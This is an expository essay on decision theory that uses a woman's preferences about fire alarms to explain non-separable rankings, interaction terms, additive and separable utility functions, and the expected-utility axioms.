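# Preferences that flip with a background condition: non-separable rankings, utility functions and the objectives of artificial agents

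## Four outcomes and a preference that flips

In decision theory, the study of how agents rank and choose between possible outcomes, an agent's preferences are non-separable when what the agent wants in one matter depends on how another matter stands. Such preferences are ordinary. For example, a diner may want white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup, and a shopper may want buns only if the shop has burgers. Economists study these preferences to learn which goods people buy together, and voting theorists study them because they make some referendums hard to answer. Computer scientists study them because software that recommends products or supports medical decisions needs a record of what its user wants. In the sharpest cases, a change in the other matter reverses the preference rather than only weakening or strengthening it.

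A woman asleep at night does not want a siren to wake her when there is no fire. If her house is on fire, she very much wants it to go off. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether there is a fire and whether the siren sounds. The numbers below show how she ranks them, with higher numbers better.

| | No siren | Siren |
|---|---|---|
| **No fire** | 10 | 8 |
| **Fire** | 0 | 3 |

Read along the rows. Without a fire, the siren takes her from 10 to 8, a change of -2. With a fire, it takes her from 0 to 3, a change of +3. The columns show no such reversal: a fire costs her 10 when the siren is silent and 5 when it sounds, so she wants no fire either way. (It is easy to slide from "she wants the siren if there is a fire" to "she would quite like a fire with a siren". She would not. That night scores 3, well below the night with a false alarm.)

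### Outcomes, rankings and numbers

An *outcome* is a full description of everything the agent cares about. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter on how economists model choice, uses coffee and beer to show why the description must be full. People can't say which they prefer until they know the time of day, the weather and what they are eating. They can rank coffee against beer at seven in the morning with cereal, or on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. The chapter therefore follows the economist Kenneth Arrow in requiring that descriptions include "everything that matters to the agent". The siren table meets this requirement only if we assume that the woman cares about nothing except fires and sirens, or at least that everything else she cares about stays the same or follows from those two.

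An *attribute* is one respect in which outcomes differ, such as whether the siren sounds. In *CP-nets*, a paper on recording people's preferences as a graph, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) build each outcome by picking one of the possible values for every attribute. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, describes a person who cares only about being free of pain and being admired, which again makes four combinations. Ten independent yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 outcomes, so anyone who has to write down a ranking will hope to describe it piece by piece.

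A *preference*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) explains, is subjective, meaning that it belongs to some agent, and comparative, meaning that it rates one thing against another. "She would rather have tonight without the siren than with it" states a preference in this sense, but "sirens are bad" does not, because it names no agent and compares nothing. A *ranking* puts all the outcomes in order, with ties allowed. To form a ranking, her preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, meaning that if she finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, she finds x at least as good as z.

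A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes and equal numbers for ties. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes an agent called Jill who writes her alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. She then numbers the lines however she likes, as long as the numbers increase towards the top. An alternative's utility is the number of its line, so it represents a position in Jill's ranking rather than an amount of pleasure or anything else she is trying to collect.

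According to a theorem in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice*, a ranking of finitely many outcomes has such a function exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences that numbers represent must have both properties, because any two numbers can be compared and the ordering of numbers is transitive. Conversely, if the preferences are complete and transitive, we can assign each outcome the number of outcomes it ranks above. If the agent prefers x to y, then x ranks above y and, by transitivity, above everything that y ranks above, so x gets the higher number. If she is indifferent between them, they rank above the same outcomes and get the same number.

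Each of the four nights scores one point for every other night it beats. No fire and no siren gets 3, no fire with a siren gets 2, fire with a siren gets 1, and fire without a siren gets 0. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (Beveridge and Calaway, 2018) does much the same for a shopper who ranks burgers and buns first, then burgers alone, then neither, then buns alone. Her ranking matches the siren ranking if "no fire" replaces burgers and "no siren" replaces buns. The paper numbers the outcomes upwards from 0 for the worst, which should again give 3, 2, 1 and 0, but its vector swaps the 2 and the 0, apparently by mistake.

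So 10, 8, 3, 0 and 3, 2, 1, 0 represent the same ranking, as would 1000, 8, 7.9, -40. On the first numbering, a siren changes utility by -2 when there is no fire and +3 when there is. On the second, it changes utility by -1 and +1. The signs are the same on every numbering, because any function that respects the ranking must put the silent night above the noisy one when there is no fire and below it when there is. The reversal therefore follows from the woman's ranking, without any assumption about how strongly she feels. The sizes become meaningful once she compares risky prospects as well as certain outcomes. Then it also matters that +3 exceeds -2 by 5, a difference called the interaction term.

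### Holding the rest fixed

Most everyday statements of preference leave out the condition that other things are roughly equal. In a passage that Boutilier and colleagues quote, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better than a square one. He meant that it would be better than a square table of about the same height, wood, finish and price, not that every round table is better than every square one.

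A *conditional preference* is a preference between two options on one attribute while everything else stays fixed. The attribute that stays fixed is the *background condition*. The woman prefers silence to the siren if there is no fire, and the siren to silence if there is one. A *flip* is a conditional preference that reverses when the background condition changes. Beveridge and Calaway already use the word, writing that the shopper's bun preference "flips" when she cannot get burgers.

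The dinner example in Boutilier and colleagues has the same structure and the same order of outcomes. Their diner always prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish and red with the vegetables. Fish with white is therefore best, followed by fish with red, vegetable with red, and vegetable with white. Another of their examples has a more complicated condition. A man dressing for the evening prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers, whatever else he wears. He wants a red shirt if the two match, because a white one would look drab, and a white shirt if they differ, because a red one would look gaudy. He needs to know the colours of both the jacket and the trousers before he can choose the shirt.

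### What a flip resembles

The woman with the siren has a single ranking, and her preference flips without any change of mind. If she were asked on a calm afternoon whether she would want the siren in a fire, she would give the same answer as she would during the fire. For an actual change of mind, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Shakespeare's Benedick, who remarks that a man loves the meat in his youth that he cannot endure in his age. That man has two rankings, one for each time of life.

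The change at midnight is in her information, because she learns which row of the table she is in. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a model of preference change on this pattern. In his model, the agent's evaluation of fully described possibilities stays the same, while new beliefs change what she wants among less fully described ones. From outside, a change of belief can be hard to tell from a change of taste. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing, all stock examples of changing tastes, can be explained by changes in prices and income alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that explanations of this kind can cover every case, and Benedick's dinner looks hard to explain this way.

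Psychologists use the phrase "preference reversal" for a preference that changes with how the question is asked, whereas in the siren example the question stays the same and the preference changes with the facts. *Decision Behavior*, a set of lecture notes by Davies (2007), describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman had people choose between payments such as $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and also had them name the smallest immediate sum they would accept for each. People chose the earlier payment 74 percent of the time but put the higher price on it only 25 percent of the time, even though the payments were the same in both tasks.

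Framing effects are closely related to these laboratory reversals. In a study by Eldar Shafir, also in Davies, the parent whom most people seemed to favour in a custody case depended on whether they were asked which parent to award custody or which to deny it. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* treats independence of framing as an assumption separate from completeness and transitivity. An agent whose preference about sirens flips when there is a fire can still satisfy this assumption, because the fire changes the situation rather than the wording of the question.

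The range of options can also sway people's choices. In another experiment, 43 percent chose a $180 Panasonic microwave oven over a $110 Emerson. When a second group could also choose a $200 Panasonic, 60 percent chose the $180 one. No single utility function could produce that shift, because the number it assigns to an oven doesn't depend on which other ovens are available. A utility function can represent the siren ranking, because fire with a siren scores 3 whichever other nights are possible. Davies takes results like these to suggest that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever cues are available. If that is right, some choices may have no stable ranking behind them, which is a worse problem for utility theory than a preference that flips.

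Wanting the siren under one condition and not under the other is consistent, because the two preferences compare different pairs of nights. The siren ranking goes from 10 to 8 to 3 to 0, with no cycle. An intransitive cycle would be incompatible with a utility function. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each improvement, can trade her way from A back to A and end up thirty cents poorer. People do sometimes have cyclic preferences. Tversky found in 1969 that a rule that violates transitivity described how 11 out of 15 subjects compared college applicants better than any transitive model did.

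### Why the siren becomes welcome

She prefers the siren because it wakes people, and people who are awake can get out. Her preference is instrumental, meaning that she derives it from other things she wants and her beliefs about what leads to what. Without those beliefs, she would not have the preference. If everyone is already out on the pavement and the fire brigade has arrived, the siren is a nuisance again. Many preferences about ordinary goods work the same way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone would rather have a load of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm or build a shelter.

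Other flips are supposed to come from the value of a combination itself, not from its consequences. Someone may think suffering is bad and still hold that it is better for a wrongdoer to suffer than to prosper, even if the punishment deters nobody, because the punishment is a fitting response to the crime. The four numbers could be the same as the siren's, so we can't tell from a table alone which kind of flip it records. One test is to suppose that the consequences are the same with and without the event, and see whether the preference still reverses. The preference about the siren does not, though a believer in deserved punishment will insist that the preference about punishment does.

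*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives some reason to be wary of that answer. If an agent has a basic desire for happiness, one would expect more happiness to be an improvement whenever everything else she cares about stays the same. So if her preference about one attribute depends on the others, perhaps she has no basic desire for that attribute, or the list of attributes leaves out something she basically wants. This seems plainly right for sirens, since the woman's basic desires are for sleep and safety, but it is much less obvious for punishment.

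Such preferences cause practical trouble when an agent has to settle one matter before the other is known. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) describes a voter who wants ham on a pizza only if it already has pineapple. While the result on pineapple is open, she has no principled way to vote on ham. The paper assumes such cases away, on the grounds that voters' preferences on separate issues are independent more often than not. When they are not independent, the results can be strange. Beveridge and Calaway recount that Steven Brams and colleagues found that the combination that wins a referendum can be one that no voter's ballot contained, and that Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou found that it can be the one every voter likes least.

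The woman with the siren is in the voter's position whenever she has to decide in the afternoon whether to switch the alarm on. Does she want it to sound, all things considered, and would she be glad to hear it? Does her ranking break any rule of expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk? Would the flip vanish if the outcomes mentioned sleep and safety instead of sirens? Is a siren in a fire a good thing, or still a bad thing that is worth having? Scoring each event separately and adding the scores would record her wishes far more simply than giving every outcome its own number, but it is not clear that any such sum could match the table. Duties raise a similar problem, because many of them apply only once someone has broken another, and turning a list of conditional statements into a ranking takes some work. These are design questions for people who build artificial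 agents, who need to know what a machine will do if its objective is a sum of scores, and what it will do if it can start the fire.

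## Which rankings are separable, and how strongly two events interact

The woman with the siren could have ranked her four nights differently. The nights are the quiet night (no fire and no siren), the false alarm, the silent fire and the fire with a siren. Without ties, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible rankings, called strict rankings. An attribute is *separable* if the agent's preference over its values is the same whatever the other attributes are. Of the 24 rankings, eight are separable in both attributes, eight in exactly one, and eight in neither.

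Someone who never wants a siren and never wants a fire must rank having neither first and having both last, but she can rank a siren alone and a fire alone in either order. Her preferences therefore allow two rankings. A person could always or never want each event, which gives four pairs of fixed preferences. Each pair likewise allows two rankings, for a total of eight.

Someone who never wants a fire, but wants the siren only if there is one, must rank the quiet night first, then the false alarm, the fire with a siren, and the silent fire. The false alarm ranks above the fire with a siren because she never wants a fire. Every other combination of one fixed preference and one that flips also determines the whole ranking. The flip can concern either event and go in either direction, and the fixed preference can go either way, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of these rankings. In the remaining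 eight, both preferences flip.

In six of the 24 rankings, the preference about the siren flips depending on whether there is a fire, so a quiet night ranks above a false alarm and a fire with a siren ranks above a silent fire.

| Best | Second | Third | Worst | Attitude to the fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | False alarm | Fire with siren | Silent fire | Never wants it |
| Fire with siren | Silent fire | Quiet night | False alarm | Always wants it |
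| Quiet night | Fire with siren | False alarm | Silent fire | Flips |
| Quiet night | Fire with siren | Silent fire | False alarm | Flips |
| Fire with siren | Quiet night | False alarm | Silent fire | Flips |
| Fire with siren | Quiet night | Silent fire | False alarm | Flips |

The woman's own ranking is at the top, and below it is that of an arsonist who wants people to watch. The other four would be strange for a householder, but they make sense for a technician who is testing a smoke detector with a small fire and mostly cares that the alarm is right. She wants there to be no fire when the siren is silent, and a fire when it is sounding.

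In five of the six rankings, the agent prefers a fire to no fire when the siren is sounding. Only the householder prefers no fire whether or not the siren is sounding. So we can't work out what someone thinks of fires just from knowing that they want the siren to sound when there is a fire and not otherwise.

### Why no sum can match a flip

A utility function is *additive* if it gives a score to each value of each attribute and the utility of an outcome is the sum of its scores. People rely on sums like this when they weigh pros and cons. An additive function is also much shorter to write down, since ten yes-or-no attributes need only 20 scores instead of 1,024 separate utilities.

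In *Separability*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz compares a small central flat with a larger and cheaper one in the suburbs. Scored on location, size and cost, the central flat gets -2 and the suburban one 0. If the flat-hunter also scores the short commute and the later mornings, the central flat wins by 0 to -2, but this counts the location three times.

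Even if a list of events counts nothing twice, their combined utility may not be the sum of a separate utility for each event. Suppose that utility is f + g, where f depends only on the siren and g only on the fire. The siren then changes utility by f(siren) - f(no siren) whether or not there is a fire, because g cancels. Additive utility therefore rules out a flip, which would require this difference to be positive in one case and negative in the other.

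To see how far the woman is from additive utility, let a be 1 if the siren sounds and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be 1 if there is a fire and 0 if there isn't. Her utility is then

u(a, b) = 10 - 2a - 10b + 5ab.

She starts from 10 on the quiet night, loses 2 for a siren and 10 for a fire, and gets 5 back if both happen. The 5 is the *interaction term*, the effect of one event on utility when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent. It is the same for the siren, 3 - (-2), as for the fire, -5 - (-10), because both calculations add the utilities of "both" and "neither" and subtract the utilities of the two outcomes with exactly one event.

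A formula of this kind can fit any four numbers, and the utility is additive when the coefficient of ab is zero. The preference about the siren flips because the coefficient of a is -2, but adding the coefficient of ab, which is 5, gives +3. For the fire, the same addition takes -10 to -5, which is still negative, so that preference doesn't flip. If sirens were useful enough in a fire to raise the coefficient of ab to 12, the fire's numbers would be -10 and +2, and the householder, like the technician, would prefer a siren with a fire to a siren without one.

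### An interaction without a flip

An interaction between two events can be too weak to reverse any preference. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, describe an agent who assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy only, 1 to being wealthy only, and 0 to being neither. Health adds 2 to her utility if she is poor and 4 if she is wealthy. Wealth adds 1 if she is ill and 3 if she is healthy. The interaction term is 2, because each adds 2 more when she has the other, but she wants each whether or not she has the other.

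If she ranks only outcomes that are certain, we can't learn anything about her from the interaction term of 2. Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, changes the utility of having both health and wealth from 5 to 3, which makes the utilities a plain sum, with 2 for health and 1 for wealth. But 3, 2, 1, 0 puts the four outcomes in the same order as 5, 2, 1, 0. Changing the 5 to 2.5 also keeps the order, but makes the interaction term -0.5. So the ranking doesn't even determine whether the interaction is positive or negative.

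We can relabel the outcomes as a sum in more than one way. In the original numbers, utility plus one is the product (1 + 2h)(1 + w), where h is 1 with health and 0 without it, and w is 1 with wealth and 0 without it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing the order of the outcomes. Logarithms also solve an exercise in Schwarz's *Separability* about a person whose utility is wealth multiplied by height.

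The numbers 3, 2, 1, 0 remove the interaction from all eight rankings that are separable in both attributes, because the best and worst outcomes in these rankings differ in both attributes and 3 + 0 equals 2 + 1. No numbers that preserve the siren ranking can remove its interaction, because the signs of the siren's two effects stay the same and the interaction is therefore always positive. But the size of the interaction is arbitrary. It is 5 with the numbers 10, 8, 3, 0, 2 with the numbers 3, 2, 1, 0, and 1,039.9 with the numbers 1000, 8, 7.9, -40.

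### What lotteries add

Utilities tell us more about an agent's preferences if she also ranks *lotteries*, sets of mutually exclusive outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose she ranks them by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes, as the axioms of expected utility theory require. Her utility function is then fixed except for its zero and unit, which we can choose, as with a temperature scale. Moving the zero doesn't change the interaction term, because the term adds two utilities and subtracts two others. Changing the unit multiplies the interaction term and every other difference in utility by the same positive number. The term's sign and its size relative to other differences are therefore facts about the agent. For the woman with the siren, the interaction term is half the amount by which the utility of a quiet night exceeds that of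 a silent fire.

The interaction can be measured by comparing how she values two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin toss. In the first, heads brings both a fire and a siren, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only a siren, and tails only a fire. The first is worth (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 to her, and the second is worth (8 + 0)/2 = 4. An agent with additive utility would be indifferent between them, because fire and siren each have a one-half chance in both lotteries. The difference in value between the two lotteries is always half the interaction term.

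Bacchus and Grove run a similar test on health and wealth. They compare "both or neither", worth 2.5, with a lottery that gives each of the four outcomes a probability of one quarter, worth 2. They call attributes *additively independent* if the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that agree on the probabilities for each attribute taken separately. This holds, according to a theorem they report, exactly when her utility is additive. For two yes-or-no events, a single coin-toss comparison is enough, since

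expected utility = 10 - 2 × P(siren) - 10 × P(fire) + 5 × P(siren and fire).

With the chances of a siren and of a fire held fixed, only the last term can vary.

An alarm is worth buying because of that term. Suppose a fire breaks out on one night in a hundred. With no alarm, her expected utility is 9.9. An alarm that goes off at random on one night in a hundred lowers it to about 9.88, while one that goes off exactly when there is a fire raises it to 9.93. Both alarms go off equally often, so the difference in value comes entirely from their timing.

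When attributes interact, someone who compares plans one attribute at a time can choose the worse plan, even if no preference flips. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, give an example in which utility is the product of two scores. Suppose the scores are for the warmth and the diving on a holiday. The first plan is equally likely to score 1 for warmth and 0 for diving, or the reverse. The second plan gives each of those results a probability of 1/4, and otherwise scores 1/3 on both. The first plan has the higher average on both attributes, 1/2 against 5/12. But its expected utility is 0, because one of its scores is always 0, while the second plan's is 1/18. Ha and Haddawy prove that this can't happen if utility is additive, or if the attributes are probabilistically independent under both plans.

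*Utility independence* lies between separability and additive independence. An attribute is utility independent if the agent's preferences among lotteries over it don't depend on the other attributes. For a yes-or-no event this amounts to separability, because the agent can rank the lotteries once she knows which value she prefers. Shoham calls utility independence qualitative and additive independence arithmetic. Health and wealth, for example, are each utility independent of the other but are not additively independent.

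For an attribute with more than two values, utility independence requires more than separability. In an example from the philosopher Paul Weirich (2015, *Separability*, not Schwarz's chapter of the same title), a shopper comparing baskets of fruit always prefers more apples to fewer, but each extra apple adds less to her utility if she already has plenty of bananas. Her ranking of guaranteed numbers of apples never changes, but her preferences between gambles on apples may depend on the bananas. Weirich calls apples *ordinally* but not *metrically* separable in this case.

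Utility independence also has a formula, which Bacchus and Grove take from the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, as do Ha and Haddawy. For an attribute to be utility independent, utility must equal a term that depends only on the other attributes, plus a score for the attribute itself times a multiplier that depends only on the others and is always positive. Her utility, (10 - 10b) + (5b - 2)a, has this form for the siren, but the siren fails the condition because the multiplier 5b - 2 is -2 without a fire and +3 with one. The fire meets the condition, since the siren halves the harm a fire does but never turns it into a benefit.

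### Complements, substitutes and correlated harms

The coin-toss test also sorts pairs of goods and pairs of harms.

| | Prefers "both or neither" (positive interaction) | Prefers "exactly one" (negative interaction) |
|---|---|---|
| **Two goods** | Complements: health and wealth | Substitutes: apples and bananas |
| **Two harms** | Harms that offset each other: a fire and a siren | Harms that compound: losing one kidney and losing the other |

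Two goods are complements, in this sense, if each is worth more with the other, and substitutes if each is worth less. Bacchus and Grove note that their agent would like health and wealth to be positively correlated. She would rather have an even chance of getting both or neither than be sure of getting exactly one without knowing which.

Economists who study consumer choice often define complements and substitutes by demand, because a ranking of outcomes without risk doesn't determine the sign of an interaction. Two goods are complements if people buy less of one when the price of the other goes up, and substitutes if they buy more. This definition relies on prices and purchases, not on choices between lotteries, so it can't be applied to pairs that nobody buys, such as a fire and a siren in the night.

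For harms, consider someone who assigns a utility of 10 to having two working kidneys, 9 to having one and 0 to having none. Losing a kidney lowers her utility by 1 if she still has the other and by 9 if she doesn't. The interaction term is 0 + 10 - 9 - 9 = -8. An even chance of losing both kidneys or neither is worth 5 to her, and losing exactly one is worth 9, so she prefers the certain loss of one. Economists call such an agent *correlation averse*, meaning that, for a given chance of each harm, she wants them to happen together as rarely as possible. If both harms are losses of £1,000, this is ordinary risk aversion, since she prefers losing £1,000 for certain to an even chance of losing £2,000 or nothing.

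The woman with the siren has the opposite attitude to fires and sirens. If both have to happen at some point, she wants them to happen on the same night.

Complements and offsetting harms are the same thing under different descriptions. If we describe Bacchus and Grove's agent by what she lacks, illness lowers her utility by 4 if she is rich and by 2 if she is poor, so illness and poverty partly offset each other, and the interaction term is still 2. In the same way, if two kidneys can substitute for each other, their losses compound. But if we redescribe only one of the events, the sign changes: the interaction is +5 between the fire and the siren, and -5 between the fire and silence. The table's labels therefore depend on what we choose to call an event, though the woman's preferences between lotteries do not.

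A strong enough interaction flips a preference in any cell of the table. If two goods are very close substitutes, adding the second may make things worse. Chatterji and Zeng (2023), in *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models*, mention a club that would rather admit one candidate than nobody but finds admitting all of them less desirable. With two candidates, the club's preference about each flips with the admission of the other. Chatterji and Zeng also mention auctions in which a large payment affects the buyer's ability to use what she has bought, so the object's value depends on its price.

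Gloves are the standard example of complements, and preferences between them can flip too. In a version Weirich describes, a person gets two gloves, each either left or right, and having one of each is best. She wants the first to be a right glove if the second is a left, and a left glove if the second is a right, so neither choice is separable. But complements don't always cause preferences to flip. Weirich points out that a tennis professional's past training makes future tennis more enjoyable, yet a better future still makes for a better life as a whole, whatever the past was like.

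### More than two attributes

With three or more attributes, a preference between combinations of attributes can flip even when no preference over a single attribute does. Schwarz's *Separability* gives an example with flats. Among flats that cost £500 a month, someone prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 at the beach, but among flats that cost £400, she prefers the 40 at the beach. Her preference between these combinations of size and location flips with the rent, even though she may always prefer more space, and always prefer the same location, when everything else is equal.

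A ranking is *weakly separable* if the agent's preference about each single attribute doesn't depend on the others. It is *strongly separable* if every group of attributes is separable, meaning that her preference about the group doesn't depend on the attributes outside it. Five attributes form 30 groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all five, but we only need to check the five groups that leave out one attribute each. Beveridge and Calaway prove that if two groups are separable, so is their overlap, and every smaller group is an overlap of some of these five.

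Three yes-or-no attributes make eight outcomes and 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 40,320 strict rankings. Of these, 384 are weakly separable and 96 are strongly separable, which is one in 420 of all strict rankings. Suppose a hamper may contain jam, tea and wine, and someone wants all three, jam least and wine most. Strong separability settles every comparison between hampers except wine against jam and tea together, which leaves two possible rankings. There are six ways to order the three items and eight ways to choose which of them she wants at all, so the total is 2 × 6 × 8 = 96.

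*Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), illustrates the two rankings with prime numbers. The divisors of 30 in order are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15, 30, and those of 42 are 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 21, 42. The largest prime comes before the product of the other two in the first list (5 before 6) and after it in the second (7 after 6). Multiplying primes adds their logarithms, so both rankings are additive.

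As the number of attributes grows, the proportion of possible rankings that are non-separable in every group of attributes tends to 1, according to a proof by Jonathan Hodge and Micah TerHaar that Beveridge and Calaway cite. We can't infer much about people from this, because they don't draw their preferences at random from all the possible rankings. But it does mean that separability is quite a strong assumption.

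### When strong separability is enough for a sum

A ranking with an additive utility function is strongly separable, because when two outcomes are compared, the scores for what they share cancel. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that a strongly separable ranking also has an additive utility function if it is complete and transitive, at least three attributes matter to the agent, the attributes vary continuously, and small changes in them do not cause jumps in her preferences.

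Continuity lets the agent make exact trade-offs. Suppose ten extra square metres would just compensate her for a rise in rent from £500 to £600, and the same ten square metres would just compensate her for a further rise from £600 to £680. The two rises then count as equal steps on her scale for rent. By repeating the procedure, with smaller steps if necessary, she can construct the whole scale. If there is a third attribute, strong separability ensures that different ways of constructing the scale agree.

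The resulting utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Schwarz sees in this a possible reply to economists who think that a utility function represents only an order. If rational preferences ought to be strongly separable, and utility ought to be additive, then the sizes of utility differences are meaningful even without lotteries. A detailed enough ranking of flats, for example, could measure these differences as well as preferences between gambles could. But the additive function may not explain how the agent bets. Someone's utility for lotteries might be a product of scores, as it was for health and wealth, and the additive function would then be its logarithm. Both functions represent her ranking of risk-free outcomes, but only the product gives the right expected utilities.

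When only two attributes matter, separability isn't enough. Here is how someone might rank flats of three sizes in three locations, with higher numbers for better flats.

| | Suburb | Centre | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Medium** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Large** | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so no preference flips. Even so, no relabelling that preserves the ranking can turn it into a sum of one value for size and one for location. She prefers a small central flat to a medium suburban one, so in such a sum the move from suburb to centre would have to add more than the move from small to medium. She also prefers a medium flat at the beach to a large central one, so the move from centre to beach would have to add more than the move from medium to large. The move from suburb to beach would then add more than the move from small to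 large, and she would prefer the small flat at the beach to the large one in the suburbs, but in fact she prefers the large one.

The condition she violates is *double cancellation*. It applies to any values A1, A2 and A3 of one attribute and B1, B2 and B3 of the other. If (A1, B1) is at least as good as (A2, B2), and (A2, B3) is at least as good as (A3, B1), then (A1, B3) must be at least as good as (A3, B2). Every additive ranking satisfies this, because the utilities of A2 and B1 cancel when the two inequalities are added. Schwarz's chapter has (A2, B3) instead of (A1, B3) in the conclusion, apparently a misprint, since an additive ranking can violate that version.

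The chapter mentions a further technical condition only for cases with uncountably many combinations of attributes, but Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that finite cases need an extra condition too. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had asked whether any sensible ordering of events from less to more likely must come from numerical probabilities. By "sensible" he meant, among other things, that adding the same non-overlapping event to both sides of a comparison never reverses it. This is strong separability for yes-or-no attributes if we read "better" for "more likely" and hampers for events. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that such an ordering must come from probabilities when there are at most four basic possibilities, but need not when there are five.

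Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, writes out a complete ranking of 32 combinations that is strongly separable but not additive. Let its five items be jam, tea, honey, cheese and wine, from least to most wanted. The trouble comes from four of its comparisons:

- jam and tea beat cheese;
- jam and cheese beat tea and honey;
- tea and cheese beat jam and wine;
- honey and wine beat jam, tea and cheese.

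Jam, tea and cheese each appear twice among the winners and twice among the losers, and honey and wine appear once among each. Whatever scores the items are given, the winners and the losers will therefore have the same total. But every winner must score higher than its loser, which would make the winners' total higher, so no scores can work. The last three comparisons can hold together, for example with 7 for jam, 10 for tea, 16 for honey, 20 for cheese and 22 for wine. With these scores only the first comparison fails, by 17 to 20.

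A general condition follows from this example. If each item appears equally often on the two sides of a list of comparisons, an agent with additive utility can't strictly prefer the same side every time. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved that a strongly separable ranking of such combinations is additive exactly when it meets this condition for lists of every length. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that strong separability guarantees this for lists of two or three comparisons, so Maclagan's four are the fewest that can violate the condition. No single maximum length is enough to check for every number of items, which is why Conder and Slinko, in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, describe the conditions as an infinite set of axioms.

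Maclagan counted the strongly separable rankings, which have no flip in any group of attributes, and found how many are additive, meaning that they fit a sum. Rankings that differ only in the names of the attributes were counted as one. With five yes-or-no attributes, 516 of 546 strongly separable rankings are additive. With six, 124,187 of 169,444 are, or about 73 percent. With seven, most are not additive, since only 214,580,603 of 560,043,206, or 38 percent, fit a sum.

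An agent whose preferences involve some interactions between events may still need far fewer numbers than a full table. Bacchus and Grove study utility functions that are sums of overlapping pieces. Suppose the woman also has a sprinkler, which she wants on during a fire and at no other time. If her utility is one function of the fire and the siren plus another of the fire and the sprinkler, then the siren and the sprinkler are additively independent once we know whether there is a fire. The sum can represent both preferences flipping with the fire because each function takes the fire as an input.

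### A part taken alone

So far, an attribute has counted as separable if the agent's preference about it stays constant when the rest changes. Weirich argues for a definition on which the agent must also rank the attribute's values taken by themselves, and this ranking must agree with her ranking of the wholes. In his example, less pepper tastes better than more on its own, but two dashes are better than one on both a carrot salad and a beet salad. Pepper is separable under the first definition because the preference is constant across salads. It is not separable under Weirich's because that preference is the opposite of the preference about pepper by itself.

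Weirich chose his definition because he wants separability to make decisions simpler. If someone has to rank whole salads before she can say which amount of pepper she prefers, the ranking of pepper saves her no work. She needs to know it independently and then be able to rely on it when she ranks salads. In much of economics and voting theory, however, there may be no independent ranking to compare with the constant preference. It isn't obvious what it would mean to rank "a stadium" or "no stadium" apart from any state of the city. The siren example fails both definitions, because a ranking of noise and silence taken alone would have to agree with her preference both on nights with a fire and on nights without one.

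Weirich also distinguishes separability from the weaker idea that the value of a whole is a function of the values of its parts. In his example, the parts are wealth and security. A rise in wealth that attracts publicity makes a well-protected person better off, but it makes someone with little security worse off because it makes a kidnapping more likely. We may still be able to work out the combined utility of a person's wealth and security from the utility of each, even though increasing the utility of wealth sometimes lowers the total.

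## Why a flip breaks no axiom of expected utility

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility exactly when her preferences obey a few axioms. Decision theorists now usually list four: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The first two apply here to lotteries as well as to outcomes. In the last two, X, Y and Z can be any lotteries, and an outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with one possible result.

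- *Continuity*: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.
- *Independence*: if she prefers X to Y, then she prefers a chance of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.

The woman with the siren satisfies completeness and transitivity because every lottery over her four nights has an expected utility. Continuity can be checked with the quiet night, the false alarm and the silent fire, which are worth 10, 8 and 0 to her. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of a quiet night and a 10 percent chance of a silent fire is worth 9, so she prefers it to the false alarm. If the chance of a quiet night drops to 70 percent, the gamble is worth 7 and she prefers the false alarm. She would break the axiom if she refused to accept any risk of a silent fire, however small, to avoid a false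 alarm. In *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, Fishburn (1988) considers continuity more a way to accommodate the real numbers than a requirement of rationality, though he finds some common sense in it.

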